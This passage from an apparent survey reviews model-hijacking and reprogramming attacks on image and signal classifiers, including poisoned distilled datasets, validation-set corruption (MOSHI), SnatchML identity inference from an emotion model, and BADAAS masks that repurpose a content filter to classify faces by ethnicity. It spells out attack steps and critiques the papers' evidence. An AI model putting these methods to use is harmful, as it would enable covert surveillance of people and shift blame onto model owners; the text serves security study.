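| Private layer only | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Both | 94.7 | 93.3 |

Training one network on both tasks accounts for nearly all of the effect. On ResNet18, the private layer alone made the result slightly worse, although the paper describes it as an improvement.

The 2021 attack had great trouble with the same pair of tasks. *CAMH* reimplemented it without access to the original code, and this version scored below 10% at hiding house numbers in a digit reader. It did much better in the opposite direction. This suggests that the disguise depends on a picture with enough detail to hide things in, and a white digit on a black background has very little.

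### A small dataset made entirely of poison

All of these poisoning attacks used many poisoned samples. Shi and colleagues reduced the number to a few hundred by attacking people who train on distilled data. Dataset distillation condenses a large dataset into a much smaller synthetic one that is meant to train a model almost as well. The attacker publishes such a set on a platform like Hugging Face or Kaggle, and the victim uses it to fine-tune a ready-made network. The attacker does not know which network the victim will choose and cannot interfere with the training, but supplies every image in the distilled set.

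The first step in making the set is to use the Transporter to hide images of the hijacking task in images of the original task. Like the Camouflager, the Transporter has two encoders, a decoder, and two losses, one for appearance and one for features. But it is a U-Net, a design for image-to-image tasks, and the weights on its two losses are adjustable. The disguised images are called osmosis samples.

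To condense the osmosis samples, the attacker next cuts each one into patches and scores each patch for realism. An observer network classifies the patch, and the score rises the better its answer agrees with the label and with a human observer's judgement. No person looks at the patches; the paper assumes that a human would agree with the label, so both parts of the score measure much the same thing. The attacker keeps the best patch from each sample and joins four of these into one picture. Single patches carried too little information, and with 25 patches per picture, accuracy on the original task nearly collapsed.

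Each composite picture then gets a soft label, which is a list of probabilities for all the classes instead of a single class name. A soft label such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer gives the model more information about the picture than "cat" would, which matters when there are only a few pictures to learn from.

The last step is trajectory matching. The attacker trains a network on the full set of osmosis samples and records its weights along the way. They then start a second network from one of those recorded points, train it briefly on the distilled set, and compare where it ends up with a later recorded point:

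loss = ‖θ̂ − θ_later‖² / ‖θ_start − θ_later‖²

Here θ_start and θ_later are the recorded weights, and θ̂ stands for the weights after training on the distilled set. If the network had just one weight, which went from 0 to 10 in the full training and from 0 to 8 on the distilled set, the loss would be 2²/10² = 0.04. If the weight had not moved, the loss would be 1. The attacker adjusts the distilled pictures to reduce this loss, so that training on a few hundred of them moves a network's weights in the same direction as training on the full set. In a test with digits hidden in CIFAR-10, leaving this step out greatly reduced accuracy on the digits but did not affect accuracy on the original task.

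With 50 images per class, hijacked models scored above 96% on hijacking tasks with ten classes and above 64% on those with a hundred. With 25 images per class, they still scored above 84% on the ten-class tasks. The attack also worked on three victim networks that the attacker had not used, which classified the hidden digits with 95.5 to 97.9% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the network that the attacker had used. When Shi and colleagues changed the network that extracts features for the Transporter, some hundred-class results fell slightly below 64%, with a minimum of 60.2%.

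On the original task, the hijacked models stayed within 1.52 percentage points of a clean model, but that clean model was also trained on distilled data. On CIFAR-10, the hijacked ResNet-18 classified only about 68% of images correctly, compared with 88% for the clean ResNet18 trained on the full dataset in *CAMH*. An owner would have to accept this 20-point drop before the attack could begin, and few would do so for a dataset as small and freely available as CIFAR-10. In one of the hundred-class tests, the hijacked model was more accurate on the attacker's task (69.6%) than on the original task (56.7%), although both used classes from ImageNet.

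"Fewest samples" also needs qualifying, because the attacker supplies fewer images but a larger share of the training data. A ten-class set with 50 images per class has 500 images, all from the attacker. In Salem and colleagues' smallest test, the 10,000 camouflaged digits made up 17% of the victim's data.

It is also unclear how one small set teaches both tasks. In the 2021 attack, clean data taught the original task and disguised pictures with the wrong labels taught the second. Here there is no clean data. The paper's pseudocode derives the hijacking label from the original label, which suggests that each digit is always hidden in the same class of picture, such as a 3 in a picture of a cat. The label would then fit both the visible picture and the hidden digit, so there would be no wrong labels to reveal the attack. But if the test images followed the same pairing, the attacker would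 need to know the digit before choosing the picture to hide it in, and a high score would be weak evidence that the attack works. The paper does not explain how the test images were paired.

The comparison with earlier attacks is not fair either. Shi and colleagues report that their attack beat the 2021 attack and the one in *CAMH* on both the hijacking task and the original task, but they ran the earlier attacks on half of the training data to imitate a shortage. The result does not show how the three attacks compare when each has the data it was designed for, and *CAMH* assumes an attacker who runs the training and would have no reason to use less data. The result is also surprising given Salem and colleagues' own test, in which cutting the camouflaged digits from 40,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

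Finally, an owner may mix real images into the distilled set. Success on the hijacking task declined only slightly while real data made up 50% or less, and dropped sharply above 70%. Shi and colleagues regard the attack as robust because people who use distilled data usually add little else. Its robustness depends on what the percentage refers to, which the paper does not specify. If it is a share of the mixture, an owner with 500 distilled images would reach 70% by adding about 1,170 real ones. If it is a share of the original CIFAR-10 training set, they would need 35,000. Accuracy on the original task also rose substantially only above 70%, so an owner who wanted a good classifier would have a reason to pass that point even without suspecting an attack.

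### Choosing the wrong candidate

*Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, by Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, describes MOSHI, an attack that has "hijacking" in its name but changes neither the training data nor the weights. Owners commonly train several candidate models with different settings, measure each one's loss on a validation set (labelled data kept out of training), and deploy the candidate with the lowest loss. MOSHI corrupts the validation set so that a different candidate is chosen.

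The attacker has to be able to change the validation data. In the white-box version they also have all the candidates, and in the black-box version they know only which designs the owner is considering. They choose a property to maximise, such as latency, the time that a model takes to answer. Each candidate then gets a weight:

α = (highest latency − this candidate's latency) / (highest latency − lowest latency)

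Candidates that take 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. A generative network is trained to produce false validation samples on which the candidates with high weights have a large loss. This makes the slow model look better than the fast ones.

The table shows how the chosen model changed when the attacker had white-box access and replaced the whole validation set. A value of 3 means that the property tripled, and a value below 1 means that the attack reduced the property it was meant to increase.

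| Property the attacker tried to increase | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen data | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| Latency | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Simulated energy use | 1.24 | 1.01 | not tested |
| Number of active neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |

The attack works well on the digits and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On spoken commands, it led to a less accurate model when that was the aim, but the attempt to slow the system down made it faster. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer account, reports an average success rate of 75%, though success depends heavily on the task.

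By the definition used here, MOSHI is a training-time attack but not model hijacking, because the attacker takes over the owner's choice of model rather than making a model do a new task. The owner trained every candidate honestly for the original task, and the selected model still does that task, only more slowly or less well. Petrucci and colleagues describe it as a "less optimal (yet legitimate)" model. The attacker has no label mapping and no function g(x) to compute.

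It could still help a hijacker. The attacker chooses the property, which could be how well each candidate suits a second task. Pajola and colleagues mention that a malicious provider might steer an owner towards designs that leak more information, but they tested only accuracy, speed and energy. The candidates would also have to differ enough in their suitability for the second task for the choice to matter, and models trained on the same data for the same task may not.

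## Hijacking a deployed model through what it has already learned

The attacks described so far either interfere with the victim's training or need a pattern that the attacker has fitted to the victim through long computation. An attacker can sometimes avoid both, because a trained network's outputs often carry information its owner did not intend. The attacker then only needs a way to interpret that information.

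### What a model picks up besides its task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, named this phenomenon overlearning. A model overlearns if training for one simple task also teaches it to distinguish sensitive attributes unrelated to that task. They trained a small convolutional network to classify face photographs from the UTKFace dataset by gender, then trained a second network to predict each person's race from the first network's features alone.

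The second network identified race correctly for 62.2% of the faces, while always guessing the most common race would have been right for 42.5%. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, so race was not a useful clue to gender for the first network. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and could still predict race from their features with 61 to 62% accuracy. A model can therefore separate groups that it never saw in training.

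In Song and Shmatikov's scenario, the attacker sees the features but not the photograph. A phone might run the first layers of a network and send only the result to a server, to keep the picture private. The attack uses the features to recover information about the photograph that the attacker did not have. Security researchers call this attribute inference, and *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) lists it among the four most representative attacks on finished models, under white-box access. The attack takes a lot of data, and Song and Shmatikov's attacker had half as many labelled examples as the victim's training set contained.

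### Finding the nearest reference

SnatchML, whose first version appeared as *Model for Peanuts* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024), needs no second network and very little data. The attacker:

1. collects at least one labelled reference sample for each class of the hijacking task;
2. runs each reference through the victim and stores the logits, or the features if they have white-box access;
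3. runs a new input through the victim and records the same kind of output;
4. measures the distance from the new output to each stored one, and answers with the label of the nearest.

In the notation used earlier, h_f leaves the input unchanged and h_g does the comparison. The distance can be Euclidean or based on the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose the victim model sorts faces into "happy" and "sad" and returns a logit for each. The attacker wants to tell three people apart and has one photograph of each. For a new photograph, the model returns the logits 3.4 and −1.2.

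| Reference | "Happy" logit | "Sad" logit | Distance from the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.28 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.84 |
| Carla | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.89 |

The attacker concludes that the new photograph shows Carla. The victim model's top label alone could not have distinguished her from Ana, because it is "happy" for Ana, Carla and the new photograph.

The attack can fail when a person's expression changes. If Carla looks sad in the next photograph, the logits might be −1 and 3. The nearest reference would then be Ben's, at a distance of 2, and Carla's own would be the farthest away. An emotion classifier's output is supposed to change with the expression and ignore whose face it is, so SnatchML depends on whatever differences between people the training has failed to remove.

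A fourth person would only add a fourth row to the table, so the hijacking task can have more classes than the victim model. As in *CAMH*, the attacker uses the logit values instead of a label mapping, but here the attacker does not need to control the victim's training.

Ghorbel and colleagues trained networks to recognize two to ten different digits, then used them to identify four to 40 people. Accuracy fell as the number of people rose relative to the number of digits, but one network, ResNet-9, still exceeded 80% in a test with five times as many people as digits.

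The attacker does not need every score either. When the victim was an ImageNet classifier, accuracy levelled off once the attacker had about the top 100 of the classifier's 1,000 logits.

### An outsider and an owner

Ghorbel and colleagues consider two attackers. The first is an outsider who queries a company's service, receives logits and wants the company to take the blame for the second task. The second is the owner of a compliant model, such as the buyer of the emotion-recognition system described earlier, who secretly uses it to track people.

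SnatchML suits the owner better than an adversarial program does. The owner can leave both the camera images and the vendor's model unchanged, so an inspector would find evidence only in the stored references and the code that compares them with new faces. The owner can also read the model's features, which usually give better results than the logits.

The outsider is in a weaker position. The company's server receives an ordinary photograph and returns ordinary emotion scores, while the identification happens on the outsider's own computer. Ghorbel and colleagues tested their attack on SageMaker, Amazon's cloud platform for machine learning, but only against models they had deployed there themselves.

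### Results when the tasks are related

The table gives the main results, in per cent, for several network designs. The upper bound is the accuracy of a model that Ghorbel and colleagues trained openly on both tasks. A dash means they reported no upper bound.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Chance | SnatchML | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Identify 40 people (Olivetti) | 2.5 | over 60 at best | – |
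| Emotion | Identify 85 people (CK+) | 1.1 | over 40 at best | up to 98 |
| Age group | Gender | 50 | 55–63 | 85–88 |
| Gender | Ethnicity, 5 groups | 20 | 27–41 | 71–77 |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 50 | up to 78 | – |
| Normal or abnormal heartbeat | 5 types of heartbeat | 20 | 59–79 | up to 98 |
| Type of heartbeat | Spoken digits | 10 | 23–26 | – |

The Olivetti result is the most striking, but it is uncertain. Olivetti is a set of 400 photographs, ten each of 40 people. Ghorbel and colleagues say that the attack identified over 60% of them through two networks, a small convolutional network and ResNet-9. Later in the paper, the same two designs reach only 56% and 48% on the same task with the features, and 32% and 23% with the logits. They do not explain the difference. The logits matter most for an outsider, and even these lower figures are around ten times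 better than guessing. Through MobileNet, a more compact design, the figure was below 8% with either kind of output.

Inferring gender from an age model barely worked. The attack was right on 55 to 63% of faces, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of SnatchML.

The ethnicity results look better only because the 20% chance level, which assumes that the five groups are equally common, is too low. In Song and Shmatikov's version of the same UTKFace collection, always guessing the most common race was right 42.5% of the time. SnatchML's best ethnicity score, obtained from an age model, was 41.5%. Unless Ghorbel and colleagues balanced the groups in their test, which they do not mention, the same guess would have scored slightly higher than SnatchML.

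For pneumonia, the text of the paper gives 76% with ResNet-9's features and 78% with its logits, but a table reverses these figures. The table is probably right, since features generally work better than logits in these experiments. The black-box result depends heavily on the victim model. The logits of two other designs gave only 54%, and those of another ResNet-9, trained for a different experiment in the paper, gave 60%.

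Heart signals gave mixed results. A model trained to recognise types of heartbeat matched 30% of recordings to the right person out of 90. Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time, which the paper misstates as 0.11%. The 59 to 79% accuracy on heartbeat types is harder to judge, because normal beats usually far outnumber the others and the paper does not give the proportions in the test. For spoken digits, the right answer was among the five nearest matches 61 to 64% of the time, but picking five of the ten digits at random would include it half the time.

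The attack scored about 100% in two further tests, but neither resembles matching a passport photograph with a picture that a security camera took years later. In both, the attacker had one neutral, passport-style photograph of each person and had to recognise the person with other expressions. One test used nine celebrities, and Ghorbel and colleagues made the other expressions by editing the neutral photographs with an AI image tool. The attack therefore only had to match an edited picture with its original, and the two may have shared the same lighting, hair and background. The other test used 47 computer-generated heads.

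An attacker with more data would get better results by training a second network, as Song and Shmatikov did. Ghorbel and colleagues compared the two methods while testing a defence. On an undefended emotion model, a trained network identified people with 84% accuracy, and SnatchML with 29%. SnatchML's method of taking the nearest reference takes little effort but leaves much of the information unused.

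### Object classifiers recognise faces better

If overlearning explained these results, an emotion model should provide more information about faces than a network trained only to classify objects. Ghorbel and colleagues' own results are evidence against this. They applied SnatchML to networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and obtained these accuracies, in per cent, with features first and logits second.

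| Hijacking task | Chance | ResNet-18, ImageNet | MobileNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 93 / 91 | 86 / 85 | 91 / 62 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 1 | 23 / 20 | 15 / 14 | 13 / 6 |
| Identify 40 people (Olivetti) | 2.5 | 91 / 87 | 76 / 73 | 94 / 64 |
| Identify people (CK+) | 1.1 | 65 / 63 | 68 / 57 | 65 / 45 |
| Emotion (CK+) | 16.6 | 56 / 60 | 48 / 53 | 48 / 48 |

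The object classifiers identified up to 94% of the Olivetti faces, and their lowest reported result on that task, 64%, is at least as good as any reported for the emotion models. The same is true of CK+, the collection on which the emotion models were trained. This may be because training for emotion rewards a network for treating different people with the same expression alike, whereas training for object classification doesn't push a network to discard the differences between faces in this way.

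The ResNet-50's logits did much worse than its features, probably because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Ten logits can hold less information about a face than the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet network.

It is also unclear how much any network contributes, because Olivetti is an easy test. Face-recognition researchers, who call the collection ORL, have long used it with eigenfaces, a method that involves no neural network. Eigenfaces reduces each photograph to a short list of numbers that capture the main ways the photographs vary, then picks the nearest known face. *A Face Recognition approach based on entropy estimate of the nonlinear DCT* (2013) reports that it identifies 80.5% of the faces with two reference photographs per person and 88.5% when every other photograph serves as a reference. *Face Recognition Machine Vision System Using Eigenfaces* (2017) reports 85 to 92.5%, depending on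 how many photographs are references.

These comparisons are not exact, because Ghorbel and colleagues do not say how many reference pictures they used for each person. Their formula requires one per person, but they describe the Olivetti attacker as having pictures with several expressions. Even so, simple arithmetic on the pixels does about as well as the best object classifier and clearly better than the emotion models, so an attacker who wanted to identify these people would be better off without the victim model.

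Ghorbel and colleagues suspect that oversized networks learn more than their task requires, but they also got results well above chance from untrained networks with random weights.

### Searching for a mask

SnatchML needs a victim model that returns a list of scores long enough to compare. A content filter with two labels gives it very little to compare. BADAAS (Backdoor-as-a-Service), a tool by Cerreta and Costa, addresses this by altering the inputs. It searches for a mask, a coarse pattern of changes applied to every image, that makes the victim's existing labels correspond to those of the hijacking task.

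For example, the attacker might want a digit classifier to tell the letter A from the letter B. They assign "4" to A and "8" to B, then look for a mask that makes the classifier give those answers. This is adversarial reprogramming, since it consists of one fixed transformation and a label mapping. Only the kind of transformation and the way the attacker finds it are new.

The mask divides the image into rectangles by repeatedly cutting areas in half. It changes each rectangle in its own way, such as by lightening, tinting, compressing or slightly distorting it. A mask with a few large rectangles is far simpler than the pattern used by Elsayed and colleagues, which had a separate value for almost every pixel.

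A genetic algorithm finds the mask by imitating natural selection. It starts with 32 random masks, applies each to a sample of labelled images and sends the results to the victim. For the letters, each mask gets the score

fitness = ‖(average confidence in "4" for As, average confidence in "8" for Bs)‖ − 0.02 × complexity

The complexity term slightly favours masks with fewer cuts. The algorithm keeps the best masks unchanged and builds new ones by combining parts of good masks and making random changes. It repeats this for hundreds of generations.

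The double bars combine the two averages into one number, but Cerreta and Costa do not say how. The usual choice, the square root of the sum of squares, would work badly. A mask that made the victim answer "4" with full confidence for every letter would score 1, while a mask that gave the right label an average confidence of 0.7 for each letter would score slightly less, 0.99. Adding the averages would give 1 and 1.4, which ranks the masks correctly.

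### From letters to faces

The first victim network read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. With the best mask, it sorted 2,000 As and Bs with 96.5% accuracy, getting 2.1% of the As and 5.0% of the Bs wrong.

Cerreta and Costa point out that this was an easy task. A handwritten A can look like a 4 and a B like an 8, so the victim model may have classified many letters correctly without a mask. They do not report the model's accuracy on unmasked letters, which would show how much the mask added.

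The second victim model was Falcons.ai's content filter, which sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa tried to make it classify the people in UTKFace photographs. They ran the search three times for each of three tasks. Each test had equal numbers from two groups, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Hijacking task | Accuracy of the three masks, % | Errors in 500 faces | Three masks voting, % |
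|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled black or white | 73, 84, 86 | 137, 81, 70 | 87 |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 65, 64, 64 | 173, 179, 179 | 68 |
| Labelled male or female | 66, 66, 64 | 170, 169, 182 | 69 |

(The paper describes a test set of 1,000 faces, but its counts of right and wrong answers add up to 500.)

For ethnicity, the best mask misclassified 39 of 250 white faces and 31 of 250 black faces. The age and gender classifiers were wrong more than a third of the time, and one gender mask correctly classified only half the people in one of the two groups. Combining three masks by vote helped a little but required three queries per face.

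Only the ethnicity result is strong, and it may reveal little about the filter. Average skin lightness differs between photographs of the two groups, and the masks can change brightness and colour. The filter might therefore be doing little more than measuring brightness against an adjustable threshold. A comparison with a simple measurement of average brightness would settle this, but Cerreta and Costa do not report one.

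They believe that the mask exploits a bias already in the filter, because all 12 searches for an ethnicity mask matched white faces with "nsfw". They suggest that the unsafe images in the filter's training data may have shown mostly white people. But their published fitness function fixes which group should receive which label before the search begins. If they used the same assignment each time, all 12 searches had to agree, whether or not the filter was biased. A fairer test would run the search with each assignment and compare how easily it finds a mask.

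### The cost of the search

The search on the content filter tests 32 masks on 800 faces in each generation and can run for 1,000 generations, so a full run for a two-class task takes 25.6 million queries. Tsai and colleagues had reprogrammed Clarifai's moderation service with about 24,000 queries. At Clarifai's 2020 price of a tenth of a cent per query, a full run to produce one BADAAS mask would cost about $25,600.

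Cerreta and Costa did not pay anything like this, because they ran the filter, a real product, on their own computer rather than attacking it as a live service. Each search took about five hours. An outsider would have had to send the live service about 1,400 images a second to finish in the same time. Once the attacker has a mask, each new face takes a single query.

### Whether the attack is really black-box

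Cerreta and Costa say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first backdoor attack that requires no access to training data or model parameters. But their paper counts making a deployed model do a second task as a backdoor, and by that definition others were earlier. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues had reprogrammed text classifiers using only their labels, Tsai and colleagues had done the same to commercial services through queries, and SnatchML needs only logits.

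The published method also seems to need more access than the attacker is allowed. The attacker may submit images and see the answers, but may not look inside the model. Yet BADAAS decides which parts of a mask to alter using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the victim's answer. Cerreta and Costa say they compute the maps with the algorithm of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. That algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, which requires the network's weights, so an attacker restricted to queries could not run it on the victim.

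Cerreta and Costa had the weights because they ran both victim models themselves. They do not mention computing the maps on a substitute network or estimating them from queries, though either might work. To estimate a map from queries, an attacker could cover one part of an image at a time and measure how far the score falls.

The attack might also work without the maps. The maps only make the search more likely to alter the influential parts of a mask, and every part keeps some chance of changing. Leaving them out would probably slow the search rather than stop it, but Cerreta and Costa did not test the attack without them.

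In a smaller inconsistency, the paper describes the digit classifier as returning only labels, but the fitness function uses the classifier's confidence in them. With labels alone, the search could count correct answers instead. That would give it less guidance, because a mask that moved many letters closer to the correct answer without changing any label would score no better. The published results therefore apply to an attacker who receives confidence scores and, for the saliency maps, can also compute gradients.

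## Why a network can do a task it was not trained for

Adversarial reprogramming and SnatchML get useful answers from a network on a task it was not trained for. Researchers have suggested that the network may reuse features it learned for the old task, that training of any kind may make a network adaptable, or that large networks may have spare capacity. Each explanation fits some of the experiments and conflicts with others.

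### Borrowed features

An image network learns to detect edges and textures, which also help with kinds of images it has never seen. To test whether this explains reprogramming, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the MNIST digits. They evidently used the same order for every digit, because shuffling each one differently would have preserved little more than its overall brightness. A shuffled digit looks like random speckle, with no strokes for an image network to detect. Even so, the six reprogrammed networks classified 96.8 to 97.2% of the shuffled digits correctly, compared with 95.0 to 97.5% of the intact ones.

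Reprogramming doesn't seem to get easier when the new task resembles the original one. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, trained networks on handwritten Chinese digits and tried to reprogram them to read Arabic ones. They had expected this to be easier than reprogramming an ImageNet classifier. But AlexNet reached only 21.8% accuracy when it had been trained on the Chinese digits, compared with 90.1% when it had been trained on ImageNet.

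Both tests used digits, and borrowed features explain those results poorly. They are a good explanation for results on photographs, however. *You Only Reprogram Once* reports that ResNet-18's ImageNet scores were enough to classify most CIFAR-10 pictures without a trained program, which would be hard to explain unless features for animals and vehicles carried over.

### Networks with random weights

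Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram untrained, randomly initialized versions of the same six networks. Five classified digits with only 10 to 45% accuracy. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.3%, close to the 95.0% of its trained version, so training the network first is not strictly necessary.

They suspected that badly scaled weights caused the other failures. If each layer made its signals 10% larger, for example, the signals would be about 117 times larger after 50 layers and about two million times larger after 152. Such extreme values make it hard to train anything, including an adversarial program.

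### Gradients that agree or cancel

Zheng and colleagues looked for one quantity that would explain both the successes and the failures. Each image of the new task gives its own gradient for the values in the frame. One program has to serve all the images, so the attacker depends on the average gradient, g. For small changes, the loss with program p is roughly

L(p) ≈ L(0) + p · g

Since each value of the program must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice under this approximation is −1 wherever g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative, and the loss then falls by

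‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

where d is the number of values the attacker can adjust. The fall is larger if there are more values to adjust, and if the gradients of different images do not cancel out. Zheng and colleagues measure the cancelling with a ratio they call gradient alignment:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁ over the images)

Suppose two images have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Lowering the first value would help with both images, but the second value would have to go down for one and up for the other. The average gradient is (1, 0), so r is 1/2. The two gradients are at right angles, which contradicts the paper's statement that right angles are enough to make r equal 1. r can equal 1 only if no value has to go up for one image and down for another.

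The table shows results for AlexNet, whose design is the same in every row. All figures are percentages.

| AlexNet trained on | New task | Accuracy | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
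| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | Chinese digits | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Nothing | Arabic digits | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Across all 14 tasks in the study, accuracy correlated with alignment after the program's training (0.98), but not significantly with alignment at the start. The two highest starting alignments, both around 92%, came from networks trained on Chinese digits, on which reprogramming failed.

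Zheng and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to a victim network assigning nearly all digits to one class or a few before any program is added. The same push away from the favoured class then helps with every image that belongs elsewhere, so the gradients align, but this push does not help the network distinguish a 3 from an 8. Gradients can also align this way in a linear classifier, which cannot be reprogrammed, so a large average gradient is not enough for reprogramming to succeed.

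The correlation of 0.98 is also weak evidence. Englert and Lazić call it unsurprising and see no clear way to use it for prediction. High accuracy can itself produce high alignment, because an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero. If this were true of all the images but one, no other gradient would cancel the remaining one, and r would be 1.

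Some evidence supports the role of input size. Using victim networks trained on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues widened the area covered by the program and digit from 64 to 224 pixels, which gave the frame about 15 times as many pixels. Accuracy on Arabic digits rose from 76.5% to 90.1% with AlexNet and from 70.6% to 90.6% with EfficientNet, a more recent network. But almost any explanation would predict that more adjustable values improve accuracy.

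The comparison between victims is more informative than the formula. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when the victim has learned a complex function from a large and varied dataset and the new task is simple. But the networks trained on digits may have done badly for a simpler reason. Their training images sat in the middle of a blank area, so nothing in the border, where the program goes, had ever affected the right answer. Laying the program over the digits would have tested this explanation.

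### A proof that random networks can be reprogrammed

The proof by Englert and Lazić, outlined earlier, shows that at least one kind of network needs no training. The network has d inputs and k hidden ReLU units, and its output is

N(x) = sum over j of a_j × ReLU(w_j · x)

Each entry of each weight vector w_j is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The hijacking task is to tell apart two opposite patterns of plus and minus values. Every input has length ρ, and noise flips each sign with probability 1/2 − τ, so the task becomes harder as τ approaches zero. The network's answer is the sign of N(x + p).

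The theorem has these conditions:

- k is no larger than d.
- As d grows, k grows in proportion to d^a, ρ grows no faster than d^b, and 1/τ grows no faster than d^c, for constants a, b and c between 0 and 1.
- 1/τ grows without limit.
- b < 1 − a/2, and c < a/2.

The expected accuracy then approaches 100% as d grows. This is an average over the random weights, so reprogramming may still fail on a particular network. If a = 1/2, for example, a network with 10,000 inputs would have on the order of 100 hidden units, and b must be below 3/4 and c below 1/4. An image whose pixels are all 1 or −1 has length √d, so b is 1/2, which is within the theorem's limit.

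The program has to suppress the unhelpful hidden units by setting k biases at once, which means solving k linear equations in d unknowns. A solution exists because k is no larger than d and random weight vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent.

The two inequalities ensure that the program has the intended effect. About half the units are unhelpful, and each receives a bias of about −√(2d/k). The input typically changes such a unit's sum by about ρ/√d. The unit stays silent if the bias is much larger than that change. This requires ρ to be well below d/√k, which gives b < 1 − a/2. The helpful units then determine the answer. Their combined output favors the correct answer by an amount proportional to τ, while random variation across the k units leaves a relative error of about 1/√k. So τ has to be well above 1/√k, which gives c < a/2.

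The theorem proves that a suitable program exists, and an attacker who has the weights could compute it by solving the equations. It does not show that gradient descent would find one. The task is also very easy, since a single weighted sum of the inputs would solve it, and real networks have many more layers than the one in the theorem.

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming harder. They considered training data in which any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two of different classes do not. If training continues long enough, every hidden unit either aligns with one of two directions or contributes nothing, so there is little variety among the units for a program to exploit. If the noise is not too strong, then for a given label mapping and every pattern on the wrong side of a dividing plane, accuracy falls towards 50% as d grows,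 whatever program the attacker uses.

But an attacker who knows the task could swap the two labels, which would put the pattern on the other side of the plane, a case the theorem does not cover. Englert and Lazić left it to future work to check whether long training protects real networks.

### Repairing the random networks

Englert and Lazić's experiments on deep networks support the suspicion about badly scaled weights. Many modern networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using an average and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network nothing has been recorded, so by default these layers leave the signals unchanged. Englert and Lazić fed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each network so that the layers could record the average and variance of their inputs. They then froze the networks and trained programs to read MNIST digits.

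They combined the digit and the program in two ways. The first used the program as a frame around the digit, as in 2018. The second enlarged the digit to the full size of the program and blended the two, giving the digit a weight of about 4.6%. The table compares their test accuracies, in per cent, with those from 2018 for the same designs. The framed digits take up about a tenth of the image's width.

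| Network | Trained, frame (2018) | Random, frame (2018) | Random, rescaled, frame | Random, rescaled, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

ResNet V2 101 shows the effect most clearly, rising from 17.6% to 78.3% with a frame in both cases. The rescaled results are averages over five random networks, and some combine successes with complete failures. Each program was also trained on only 1.2 million images, compared with 20 million for the random Inception V3 in 2018. More training might have narrowed the gap to the trained networks.

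So most of the 2018 failures are weak evidence about whether a network needs to learn anything before an attacker can reprogram it to read digits. Training still helps, since every trained network in the table scores higher than its random versions. Nobody in these studies reprogrammed a rescaled random network to sort photographs, the task where learned features should matter most. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the blended programs scored only about 70 to 77%.

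### Spare capacity

Ghorbel and colleagues suspected that oversized networks learn more than their task requires. To test this, they varied the width (the number of channels in each layer) of four emotion-recognition networks from a quarter to two and a half times the standard, then used SnatchML to identify people.

Wider networks generally gave better results, but the gains were modest. A small convolutional network's accuracy at identifying people from CK+ improved by around 13% at 1.25 times the standard width and then levelled off. MobileNet gained 6% at most. ResNet-9 gained 2% on CK+ and 9% on the Olivetti faces.

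This does not show that the extra capacity went into learning about faces, because a wider network also produces more features, which would give SnatchML more to compare even if the weights were random. Testing untrained networks of the same widths could separate the two effects.

Ghorbel and colleagues also attribute MobileNet's low scores to its compact design, which would leave less room for extra learning. Their own results contradict this explanation, since a MobileNet trained on ImageNet did far better on the Olivetti faces than the one trained on emotions.

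The random networks are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Ghorbel and colleagues ran SnatchML on a small convolutional network with random weights. (The columns of their table are labeled "Trained on CK+", but the caption describes random weights, and the scores differ from those of the trained version.) All figures are percentages.

| Hijacking task | Chance | Random network, features | Random network, logits | ImageNet ResNet-18, features |
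|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 80 | 30 | 93 |
| Identify people (CK+) | 1.1 | 67 | 47 | 65 |
| Emotion (CK+) | 16.6 | 48 | 42 | 56 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 23 |

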